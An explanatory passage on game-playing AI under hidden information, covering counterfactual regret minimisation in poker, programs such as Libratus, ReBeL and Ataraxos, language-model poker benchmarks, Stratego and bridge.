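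Suppose the first player holds the king and bets against an opponent who knows the player's strategy. If the player bets only with kings, the opponent always folds and the player wins 1. If the player also bets with every jack, a bet is equally likely to mean a jack or a king. An opponent with the queen then breaks even on average by calling and loses 1 by folding, so they call. Betting with the king now wins 2 against a queen and 1 against a jack, or 1.5 on average. The bet is worth more, even though the cards, pot and action are the same, because the player would also have bet with a jack.

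The Bellman equation requires a value for each action in each state, but in this game an action has no fixed value until the player has decided how to play every card. For example, bluffing with a jack earns −1/2 on average if the opponent folds queens and −2 if the opponent calls with them, and the opponent's choice depends on how often the player bets kings.

Ferguson and Ferguson study a simpler model in *The Endgame in Poker* that shows how a player should balance bluffs and winning hands. One player has either a certain winner or a certain loser and may bet an amount B into a pot of P. The opponent risks B to win P + B, so a call breaks even when the bettor has B bluffs for every P + B winning hands. A bluff risks B to win P, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability P/(P + B). In Kuhn poker the pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so the bettor should have one bluff for every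 three kings, and the opponent should call two times in three. The second player reaches that rate by calling with every king and a third of its queens. Larger bets justify more bluffing, and a bet the size of the pot would justify one bluff for every two winning hands.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In Kuhn poker, one can find these balances by hand. For larger games, researchers mostly use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Two copies of a program play against each other, and each gradually shifts towards the actions that would have earned it more in past play.

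The *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned than the player's current strategy did. In *regret matching*, the player adds up each action's regret over all rounds so far, counts negative totals as zero, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

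In a game with many decisions, the program needs a regret for each information set. CFR bases it on the *counterfactual value* of a move m in information set I:

v(I, m) = Σ π(h) u(h, m), summing over the situations h in I.

Here u(h, m) is the player's expected winnings after move m in situation h if both players then follow their current strategies. The weight π(h) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead to h, assuming the player makes every move needed to get there. Because π(h) leaves out the probabilities of the player's own moves, the player can keep learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

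The program starts with equal probabilities everywhere and repeats four steps:

1. It computes the counterfactual value of every move in every information set under the current strategies.
2. It subtracts the value of the current mixture from the value of each move and adds the result to that move's total regret.
3. It adds the current strategy to a running average, weighting each information set by how likely the player's own actions were to reach it.
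4. It uses regret matching to set the strategy for the next round.

In round one of Kuhn poker, both players choose each action half the time. When the first player holds a jack, betting has a counterfactual value of −1/6 and checking −5/12. This gives betting a regret of 1/8 and checking −1/8, so in round two the player bluffs with every jack. By then the opponent has learned to call with every queen, so betting is worth −2/3 and checking −1/3. Total regret is now 1/8 for betting and 5/24 for checking, so in round three the player bluffs with 37.5% of jacks.

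The strategies may keep swinging like this as each player responds to the other, but their averages converge. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of that player's positive regrets at each information set. With regret matching, each of these regrets, averaged over T rounds, is at most a constant divided by √T.

If both players in a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose the first player has earned u per round on average, and neither player could have earned more than ε extra per round with any single fixed strategy. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against the opponent's past strategies as it does against the average of those strategies, so no strategy can earn more than u + ε against the second player's average strategy. The second player has earned −u per round, so by the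 same reasoning the first player's average strategy earns at least u − ε against any opponent. Each average strategy is therefore within 2ε of the best possible guarantee.

The argument uses the same number u for both players, which is valid only in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, low regret implies only that average joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a standard result that Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) state in *Implicit Strategic Optimization*. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy, but the players' actions may be correlated. If each player follows its own average strategy independently, those strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium.

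In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster version of CFR to essentially solve heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The no-limit game is far too large for that, so designers make the program treat similar hands alike and consider only a few bet sizes, an approach called *abstraction*. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, works this way. An opponent can cause trouble for such a program by betting an amount its abstraction lacks. According to *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), designers first dealt with this by interpolating between the nearest situations in the abstraction, and later by having the program solve the rest of the hand afresh.

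### Why part of a poker game cannot be solved alone

A chess program can analyse a position without knowing how it arose, but in poker this can go badly wrong. In Kuhn poker, if the first player bets with kings and jacks in the equilibrium ratio of three to one, a second player with the queen loses 1 on average whether it calls or folds. Someone who solved only the part of the game after the bet could therefore accept "always fold" as a solution. But always folding is the timid strategy that let the first player earn 1/9, because the first player can respond by betting more jacks, a decision outside the part that was solved.

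*Safe re-solving* prevents this by recording, for each hand the opponent might hold, the value the opponent can expect under the strategy worked out so far. The program then adds an imaginary choice to the start of the new problem, where the opponent looks at its hand and either takes the recorded value or plays on. If the program finds a strategy against which the opponent cannot gain by playing on with any hand, the program's strategy for the whole game is no more exploitable than before.

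In the Kuhn example, the recorded values are −1 for the jack and 7/6 for the king. If a player holding the queen calls with probability c, betting is worth (−1 − 3c)/2 with the jack and (2 + c)/2 with the king. Betting the jack is worth no more than its recorded value only if c is at least 1/3, and betting the king only if c is at most 1/3. Safe re-solving therefore recovers the equilibrium calling probability of 1/3, which the isolated problem did not determine.

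DeepStack, a program built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, re-solves the game in this way at every decision. It looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point, so it never needs a complete strategy. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, first computes a rough "blueprint" strategy for the whole game by abstraction. In the later betting rounds, it re-solves the rest of the hand in more detail, using the exact amount the opponent has bet. During its main match, it also improved the blueprint overnight for bet sizes its opponents had been using.

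### Public belief states

Brown and other colleagues took a different route in 2020 with the program ReBeL. An observer who knows both players' strategies, and sees the bets and shared cards but no private cards, can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of every hand each player might hold. These probabilities and the public facts together make up a *public belief state*. In Kuhn poker with a = 1/3, the observer starts with equal probabilities for the first player's card. After a bet, the probabilities are 25% for the jack and 75% for the king. After a check, they are 40% for the jack and 60% for the queen.

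Suppose each player announces the probability of taking each action with every possible hand, and a dealer who sees the cards draws the action using the probabilities for the player's actual hand. Both players can then compute the next public belief state from the announcement and the action. This turns a game with hidden cards into one in which everyone sees the state, much as a POMDP becomes an MDP over beliefs. The main difference is that a move in the new game is a whole table of probabilities, covering every hand the player could hold. The value of a bet depends on the entire table, and the new game represents this dependence directly.

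ReBeL learns the values of public belief states through self-play. At each state it runs CFR a few actions ahead, using a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point, and then trains the network on the result. Brown and colleagues proved that the method approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games as the network's errors shrink and the number of CFR rounds grows.

A public belief is correct only if the players follow the strategies the observer assumes, and a real opponent may do something else. ReBeL handles this by stopping CFR at a random iteration and playing the strategy from that iteration. The opponent cannot tell which iteration was used, so on average it faces a strategy close to equilibrium.

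The amount of computation grows with the number of possible hands. There are 1,326 ways to draw two cards from 52, so a public belief state in heads-up hold'em contains 2,652 probabilities, and every move needs a table with 1,326 rows. A computer can handle tables of this size. Omaha, a version of poker with four private cards, has 270,725 possible hands, and in Stratego the hidden pieces can be arranged in far too many ways to list.

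### Matches against professionals

Researchers measure results in *big blinds* per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) says that strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The best-known matches went as follows.

| Program | Year of match | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
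|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 49 |
| Libratus | 2017 | four heads-up specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | five professionals at a six-player table | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| ReBeL | 2020 | Dong Kim, who had also played Libratus | 7,500 | 16.5 |

DeepStack's margin is the largest, but Libratus faced stronger opposition. Most of DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the heads-up game, and only 11 of the 33 finished the requested 3,000 hands. Libratus beat heads-up specialists over 20 days, with prize money at stake. According to Li and colleagues, Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours of computing. Pluribus, also by Brown and Sandholm, needed only about 12,400 core-hours for its blueprint strategy.

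Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* presents a program that learned by self-play and does no re-solving during a hand. Over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the program won 1.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 3.7. Many studies now use a correction called AIVAT, which estimates how much a player gained from luck in the cards and in random choices, then subtracts it. The correction adds no bias, and Provost and colleagues report that it gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands.

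Even a precise win rate does not measure exploitability. Researchers can compute the best response exactly in the tiger problem or Kuhn poker, but no-limit hold'em is too large, so they use substitutes such as *local best response*, an opponent that knows the program's strategy but plans as though the betting would stop after its next action. The program is exploitable for at least the amount this opponent wins, though a better opponent might win much more.

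### With more than two players

Pluribus played six-handed poker, where equilibrium play carries no guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out!*, note that the guarantees for regret minimisation hold in two-player zero-sum games. With six players, the winnings still add up to zero, but one player's mistake can benefit a second at the expense of a third. Three-player Kuhn poker has equilibria where one player can move profit from one opponent to the other without changing its own.

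A player may also have no single expected payoff from equilibrium play. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley found that their game has a well-defined value if the ante is no larger than the bet or more than four times as large, but not in at least two cases in between.

Pluribus used much the same methods anyway. It computed a blueprint through self-play with a form of CFR and searched a few actions ahead during play. At the end of each search, it let every player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This kept it from assuming that opponents would never adjust. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice the standard error of 2.5, which is good evidence that it could beat those professionals. The result gives no assurance that it would beat players who work together, or win at a table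 where the others' habits happen to combine badly for it.

### Safe play or exploitation

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A *value mistake* is an action that loses money against equilibrium play, such as calling with the jack in Kuhn poker. A *frequency mistake* is taking reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. The timid player who always folds the queen makes only frequency mistakes, so the equilibrium strategy earns nothing extra against that player. In rock-paper-scissors every mistake is a frequency mistake, so an equilibrium player breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

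Full-scale poker offers so many chances to lose value through mistakes that equilibrium-style programs have beaten strong humans without studying their play. These programs still win less than they could against weak players. An honours thesis by Li (2026) describes a program that estimates its opponent's habits and moves between safe and exploitative play. It did not beat Slumbot, but it won considerably more than Slumbot did against opponents with obvious flaws.

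Whether to exploit a habit depends on how likely the opponent is to adapt. The best response to the timid Kuhn player earns 1/6 more than equilibrium play against that player, but 4/9 less against an opponent who has adapted. It is therefore better on average if the chance that the opponent has adapted is below 27%. In the tiger game, where the penalty for being wrong is far larger, the corresponding figure was 3.4%.

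Some best responses are also safer than others. Calling with the queen one time in three, instead of every time, earns the same against the timid player. It also reduces the loss from 1/2 to 7/18 against an opponent who knows the strategy, and raises the threshold from 27% to 33%. In 2007 Michael Johanson and colleagues generalized this idea. Their method computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow its observed habits with some probability and can otherwise play freely. Raising that probability makes the resulting strategy more profitable against those habits but less safe if the opponent departs from them.

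Exploitation also requires information that players gain slowly in poker. After a few hundred bets, a player can estimate fairly well how often an opponent folds, but knows much less about which hands the opponent folds, because folded cards stay hidden. An opponent can also deliberately create a false impression and then change strategy. In heads-up poker, equilibrium play is the better default against strong or unfamiliar opponents, and exploitation is profitable against stable habits that a player has seen many times.

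### Language models at the table

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about poker, but for a long time they played it very badly. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues tested general-purpose models, without tools or special training, over 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. This program, made by a company that sells poker training tools, approximates equilibrium play and had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands after adjustment for luck. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136.2, more than twice the 64.6 that a player loses by folding at every opportunity.

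Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. On a board with two fours, Claude Opus 4.6 held a third four but reasoned as though it had only a king and a queen. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports another recurring flaw, a "knowing–doing" gap in which a model's action does not follow from its reasoning.

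The models also mixed their actions too little. Like an agent in an MDP, they seemed to choose the action that would earn most with the hand they held, without considering how they would play the other hands they might have had. When an opponent had raised, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, like a Kuhn player who bets only with kings, so a clever opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark does not penalise mistakes in how often a model takes each action. The loss of 16 therefore probably understates what an opponent who studied GPT-5.3 could win.

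Li and colleagues tried giving models expert rules in May 2026. Their PokerSkill software reads the cards and the betting, sorts the situation into categories and looks up advice written by experienced players. It also sets a limit on how much betting each type of hand can support, which leaves the model a few reasonable actions to choose from. This cut GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. The rules without a model also lost 13.2, so the combination did better than either part. PokerSkill doesn't run a solver during play, but much of its advice comes from people who learned from solvers.

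Models can beat one another without playing close to equilibrium. Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker to their Game Arena in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tournament there in which ten models played 900,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair of models played every set of deals twice, swapping cards the second time. The models played in blocks of 100 hands, could read the record of the block so far, and saw both players' cards after every hand. The organisers wanted to test whether models could adapt, and told them to start from equilibrium play and depart from it to exploit their opponents' weaknesses.

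GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and beat all nine opponents, while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Grok 4 beat only three opponents, but it won so heavily against them that it came third with a gain of 27.1. In the GTO Wizard test, Grok 4 had lost 60 per 100 hands, about as much as it would have lost by always folding. The two tests differed in stack sizes and instructions, but the contrast suggests that much of Grok 4's success came from the weakness of its opponents.

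*Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 tournaments among seven models, with 1,000 hands in all. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of nine measures of skill, while Grok came first on that average and second in chips. With so few hands, luck may explain much of the chip rankings.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, rated 28 models on nearly 30,000 blocks of 100 hands played up to 8 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 439, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 417, GPT-5.5 on 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 379, though the uncertainty ranges of the first three overlap. GPT-6 Astra's 27-point lead over GPT-5.5 means it should win about 54% of blocks between them. The poker data do not include Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which took three of the top places across the other games.

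These ratings compare the models only with each other, so they do not show how GPT-6 Astra would do against near-equilibrium play. By mid-2026 no language model had beaten GTO Wizard AI, according to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 per 100 hands without help, and GPT-6 Astra's small lead over it suggests that GPT-6 Astra would probably lose too if it had to rely on its own reasoning. A model can play well more easily if it can use software. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* presents ToolPoker, in which the language model calls a solver to choose the action and then explains the choice.

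## Stratego: when too much is hidden to list every possibility

Public belief states are practical in hold'em because a player can have only 1,326 different hands. In Stratego, a two-player board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. A computer checking a billion arrangements per second would need over two million times the age of the universe to check them all. A Stratego program therefore has to play well without writing down its full belief state.

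The players take turns moving one piece on a ten-by-ten board. Most pieces have a rank, from Marshal down to Spy, and each player also has six Bombs and a Flag, which cannot move. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and normally the lower-ranked one leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

Every move reveals something about a player's hidden pieces. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that retreats from a known Captain is probably weaker than a Captain. Players exploit such inferences by bluffing, for example by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. The value of this advance, like that of a bet in poker, depends on how often the player would make it with a strong piece.

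### Why self-play can go in circles

*Policy-gradient* methods train a neural network by making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. This improves the policy if the environment is fixed and each update is small enough, but in self-play the opponent changes after every update.

Matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same difference for the second player. The first player's expected winnings are xy and the second player's are −xy. If each player moves up the slope of its own expected winnings with step size η, each round adds ηy to x and subtracts ηx from y.

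These updates multiply x² + y² by 1 + η² every round, so the players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. Suppose η is 0.1, the first player starts with 60% heads and the second starts with 50%. The second player shifts towards tails, the first follows, the second returns to heads, and so on. After 63 rounds the first player favours heads again, but now plays them 64% of the time. With a smaller η, the players still drift away, but more slowly.

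*Regularisation* adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as choosing at random. If the penalties are αx²/2 and αy²/2, each update also pulls x and y back towards zero. The players now spiral inwards, provided that

η < 2α/(1 + α²).

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the first player moves from 60% heads to within one percentage point of 50% in the same 63 rounds. With α = 0.05, the steps are slightly too large for the penalty, so the spiral still widens.

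The penalty usually moves the solution as well. Suppose a match on heads pays the first player 3 instead of 1, so both players should choose heads a third of the time. With α = 0.5, learning settles at 40% heads for the first player and 30% for the second. With α = 0.1, the figures are 34.5% and 32.3%. A learner can therefore start with a strong penalty and large steps, which give fast and stable progress, and then reduce both together to approach the true equilibrium.

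Regret minimisation deals with cycling by averaging the strategies from all rounds. This is hard to do with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not in general produce the average of their strategies. With enough damping, the latest network can be good enough to use without averaging.

### DeepNash and its successor

In 2022 Google DeepMind introduced DeepNash, which learned Stratego through regularised self-play. Training penalised departures from a reference policy, replaced the reference with the resulting policy, and repeated these steps. DeepNash did not look ahead during a game. It won 42 of the 50 games that its developers counted on Gravon, an online games site.

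Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program, let alone one that never changed its strategy. Their paper presents a rival program, but their argument is supported by a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, where DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

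Their own program, Ataraxos, was the first to play Stratego better than the best humans. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026.

Ataraxos learned from self-play alone. One network learned to set up the pieces, and another learned to move them. The move network is a *policy–value network*, which gives a probability for every legal move and predicts the result of the game. The penalty for the setup network favours varied setups, and the one for the move network favours picking a movable piece at random and then one of its moves at random. During training, the researchers reduced the penalties and the size of the move network's updates. The program stayed weak if the penalties were reduced too slowly. Reducing them too fast gave quick early gains, but play then became too predictable, learning stalled,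 and the program was often easy to exploit.

After self-play finished, the researchers trained a *belief network* on games between copies of the final program. The simulator records what every piece is, so the network could learn to predict the hidden pieces from what a player can see. It generates plausible arrangements by sampling the hidden pieces one at a time, each based on the pieces already sampled, so it never has to compute probabilities for all 10^33 arrangements.

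Before each move, Ataraxos combines the two networks in a search:

1. The belief network samples arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game on from these arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides. In the main match it used 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves.
3. The move network predicts the result from the positions reached, and the average prediction is the candidate's estimated value.
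4. The program makes one more learning update, which applies only to the current decision, and draws its move at random from the updated probabilities.

The search took about 1.26 seconds per move on one graphics processor (GPU). It averages over hidden states, as QMDP does in aircraft collision avoidance, but it also accounts for the value of information, which QMDP ignores. In the simulated continuations, a network chooses each side's moves using only what that side could see, so identifying an enemy piece is still valuable.

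The last step has penalties like those in training. If we ignore the weaker of the two, the new probability of a move is proportional to

old probability × e^(Q/0.02),

where Q is the move's estimated value. Suppose that values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and that the network considers two moves equally likely. If one has an estimated value 0.02 higher than the other, the update raises its probability from 50% to 73%. A program that simply took the move with the highest estimate would choose it every time.

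This restraint was essential. On a scale where a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%, the move network had a rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. Removing the penalty for departing from the network's own probabilities lowered the rating to 1,733, well below the rating without search. The estimates assume an opponent that plays like Ataraxos, and the unrestrained search relied too heavily on that opponent's peculiarities, much as a best response in poker can fail against anyone who plays differently. Replacing the learned beliefs with ones suited to an opponent who moves at random lowered the rating from 2,218 to 2,148, so much of the benefit of search seems to come from better guesses about the hidden pieces.

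### Results against people and programs

Sokota and colleagues had Ataraxos play 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Good play in Stratego involves so much randomness that even strong players lose fairly often, and a score of 85% was unprecedented at the top level. The program also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

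Players found its pieces hard to identify from their movements. It used some kinds of bluff less often than people do, but it also made bluffs that people consider far too risky. It put strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and when it was losing, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players thought rude.

The training cost was low for a result of this kind.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
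|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 specialised processors for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The same approach worked in other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, the network without search beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each. Its closest series was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, it had 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws in a second series against Niemeijer, who had already had 50 games to study a similar opponent. The improvement is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it may be partly luck.

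In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, teams of two copies of Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25, a new record. Because the teammates were copies, the result does not show how well Ataraxos would cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two, Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.199 points a deal over 10,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.015.

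### Winning a series and being hard to exploit

The match with Niemeijer was a tougher test than DeepNash's games on Gravon. It lasted three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between games. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. He also received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, on top of a $1,000 fee.

Twenty games against one person still provide little evidence about exploitability. Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute a best response, and a weakness may exist even if an opponent doesn't find it in three weeks.

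The Go program KataGo illustrates the danger. Nothing is hidden in Go, and KataGo plays it far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against it, though they did not play Go well in general. One of them got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Human experts learned to win the same way unaided, and training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

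Ataraxos could have a similar blind spot that none of its matches exposed. Because the program randomizes its choices, an opponent would have more trouble steering it into the same mistake every time, but randomizing does not correct the network's misjudgment of a position. The code is public and a full training run costs under $8,000, so researchers could train a copy and then train an attacker against it. That would test exploitability much better than more games against champions.

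In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo. Shin won the July series 2–1 after losing the first game, but he had a head start of two stones in every game. The head start was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

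The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect the lead, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) also describes. The series gives a rough idea of the head start the best human needs under those conditions. Wang and colleagues' programs won without a head start by exploiting a specific flaw.

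### How much special machinery a game needs

For years, many researchers thought that ordinary policy-gradient learning was unsuited to games with hidden information. They instead built systems that averaged past strategies, trained against growing populations of opponents, or used neural networks to approximate regret minimisation. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Max Rudolph and colleagues compared these systems with simple policy-gradient methods in games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. With careful tuning and a simple regulariser, the policy-gradient methods did as well or better. These results provide direct evidence about exploitability, which the Stratego matches do not, though the games were much smaller.

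*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applies an even simpler method to a larger game. In Generals.io, two players expand armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each sees only the area around its own territory, plus both players' total land and army size. The program always played against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, plus a bonus for varied play. An earlier program for the game had needed human replays, extra rewards and a population of opponents.

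After a week of training on four GPUs, the new program won 82.5% of the 1,147 rated games it played online over two months. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18. It has no separate belief network, but something like a belief seems to have formed inside it. One part of the network focuses on areas of the map where the enemy base might be. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, this part focused most on the correct block of nine squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess.

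*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies a weakness of plain policy-gradient learning in games like these. Most programs use generalised advantage estimation (GAE) to decide whether an action was better than expected, and GAE relies partly on what happened later in the same game. In matching pennies at equilibrium, heads and tails are equally good for the first player. But if the second player chooses afterwards, without seeing the first choice, GAE can score heads as +1 or −1 depending on the second player's choice. Such noise often fades in an MDP because the policy becomes more predictable as it improves, but it persists in a game whose equilibrium requires random play, even if the program's predictions are perfect.

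To fix this, Fan and Farina learn a value for each action and average over the actions a player might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the average of +1 and −1 is 0, the right answer. In three games with tens of millions of information sets each, this lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives, with about 5% more computation. In hold'em, their program beat Slumbot by 3.3 ± 1.9 big blinds per 100 hands without looking ahead. In dou dizhu, it beat PerfectDou by 0.152 points a deal. Sokota and colleagues report the same margin for Ataraxos's network without search, and 0.199 with search.

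Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm's program Obscuro (2025) relies much more on search. It plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player can often list the positions that fit what it has seen. But it also has to consider what the opponent thinks possible in each of those positions, and this regress of beliefs about beliefs soon makes the full list unmanageable. Obscuro cuts the regress short, builds a game tree from a sample of the possible positions, and solves the tree by regret minimisation. It beat the best human players. Sokota and colleagues suggest that this kind of search could improve Ataraxos, whose search makes only a single update and so gains less and less from extra computing time.

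All of these programs use some game-specific design. Obscuro relies on the ordinary chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions. The Generals.io program began training with the two bases close together, because a program moving at random would almost never have found a distant base. Ataraxos receives 487 grids of numbers describing the board and recent moves. Some record which pieces have threatened, evaded or protected others, and some give the probability of each hidden piece's type if the opponent had played at random. People chose these features using their knowledge of Stratego, so the features are harder to transfer to other games than the learning method is.

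All the self-play programs also depended on fast simulators that follow the rules exactly. At half an hour a game, two people would need more than 9,000 years to play the 163 million games Ataraxos learned from. Its simulator runs millions of moves a second while enforcing the complicated rules against endlessly chasing a piece. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU. They checked it by replaying 10,000 real games, and every square matched the official version at every turn.

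Few problems outside games come with a simulator that accurate. A sepsis researcher who had one would not need to infer the effects of drugs from doctors' past choices, and could test a new policy on millions of simulated patients. Zewe mentions business negotiations and military manoeuvres as possible uses for Ataraxos's methods. A simulator for a negotiation would have to include what the other side wants and what it could do if the talks failed, which a negotiator often does not know. Both sides can also gain from an agreement, so even with a perfect simulator, self-play would not provide the protection that equilibrium strategies give in a zero-sum game.

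## Bridge: partners and opponents with different hidden cards

Heads-up poker and Stratego have two opposing players. In bridge, each player also has a partner, who wants the same result but holds different hidden cards and is not allowed to describe them.

Four people form two partnerships, North with South and East with West, and each receives 13 cards. During the *play*, they take turns to put down a card, following the suit of the first one if they can. The four cards make a *trick*. The highest card of the suit led wins the trick, unless somebody who has no cards of that suit plays a *trump*, a card from a suit that beats the other three.

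Before play, an *auction* settles which suit, if any, is trumps and how many of the 13 tricks each side needs. A bid of "three no trump", for example, is an offer to take nine tricks (six plus three) with no trump suit. Each bid must be higher than the last, and the final one becomes the *contract*. One member of the partnership that made the contract, the *declarer*, then plays both partners' hands. The declarer's partner, the *dummy*, lays their cards face up and makes no more decisions. The opposing partnership defends.

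*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives the scores in three no trump as 400 for nine tricks, 430 for ten and a loss of 50 for eight. A partnership that stops in one no trump and takes nine tricks scores only 150, so partners have good reason to find out how strong their combined cards are. In tournaments, several tables play the same deals and each pair's result depends on how its score compares with those at the other tables, which removes much of the luck.

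### Why a partnership is not one player

The laws of bridge let partners exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play, not through words, gestures or pauses. Partners may agree in advance what their bids mean. Opponents have a right to ask about these agreements, called *conventions*, so they also learn from a bid meant to inform the bidder's partner.

Suppose South has a strong hand and must choose between three no trump and one no trump. North's hand is equally likely to be good enough for nine tricks or only eight, and North can make either of two low bids before South decides.

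| What South does | Score if nine tricks | Score if eight tricks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores North's bid and goes to three no trump | 400 | −50 | 175 |
| Reads North's bid correctly | 400 | 120 | 260 |
| Reads North's bid the wrong way round | 150 | −50 | 50 |

Either of the two bids works equally well to mean "nine tricks", as long as both partners use the same code. If they use opposite codes, they do much worse than if North had said nothing.

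When the opponents follow fixed rules, the partners face a *decentralised POMDP*, in which several agents share one reward but each acts only on what it has seen. A single belief state no longer summarises the problem, because each partner has a different belief and North's best bid depends on what South will infer from it. This is the NEXP-complete team problem from the first section.

When the opponents respond, the problem becomes a game between two teams, and Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for it. If North's bid means nothing and South ignores it, neither can do better by changing alone. Their 175 is therefore an equilibrium result, although together they could get 260. A stronger standard is an equilibrium between teams, in which neither partnership could gain by changing its whole joint plan. Such a plan protects a partnership even against opponents who know it, which suits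 bridge because its conventions are public.

It is also harder to compute. One can describe a partnership as a single player, but that player forgets North's cards whenever it acts for South, so it lacks the perfect recall that the efficient linear programmes and the usual guarantees for regret minimisation require.

### Playing as if the cards were visible

After the auction the declarer has no partner to inform, and the problem is much simpler. The declarer can see 26 cards and the first card the defenders lead. The other 25 can be split between the two defenders in about 5.2 million ways.

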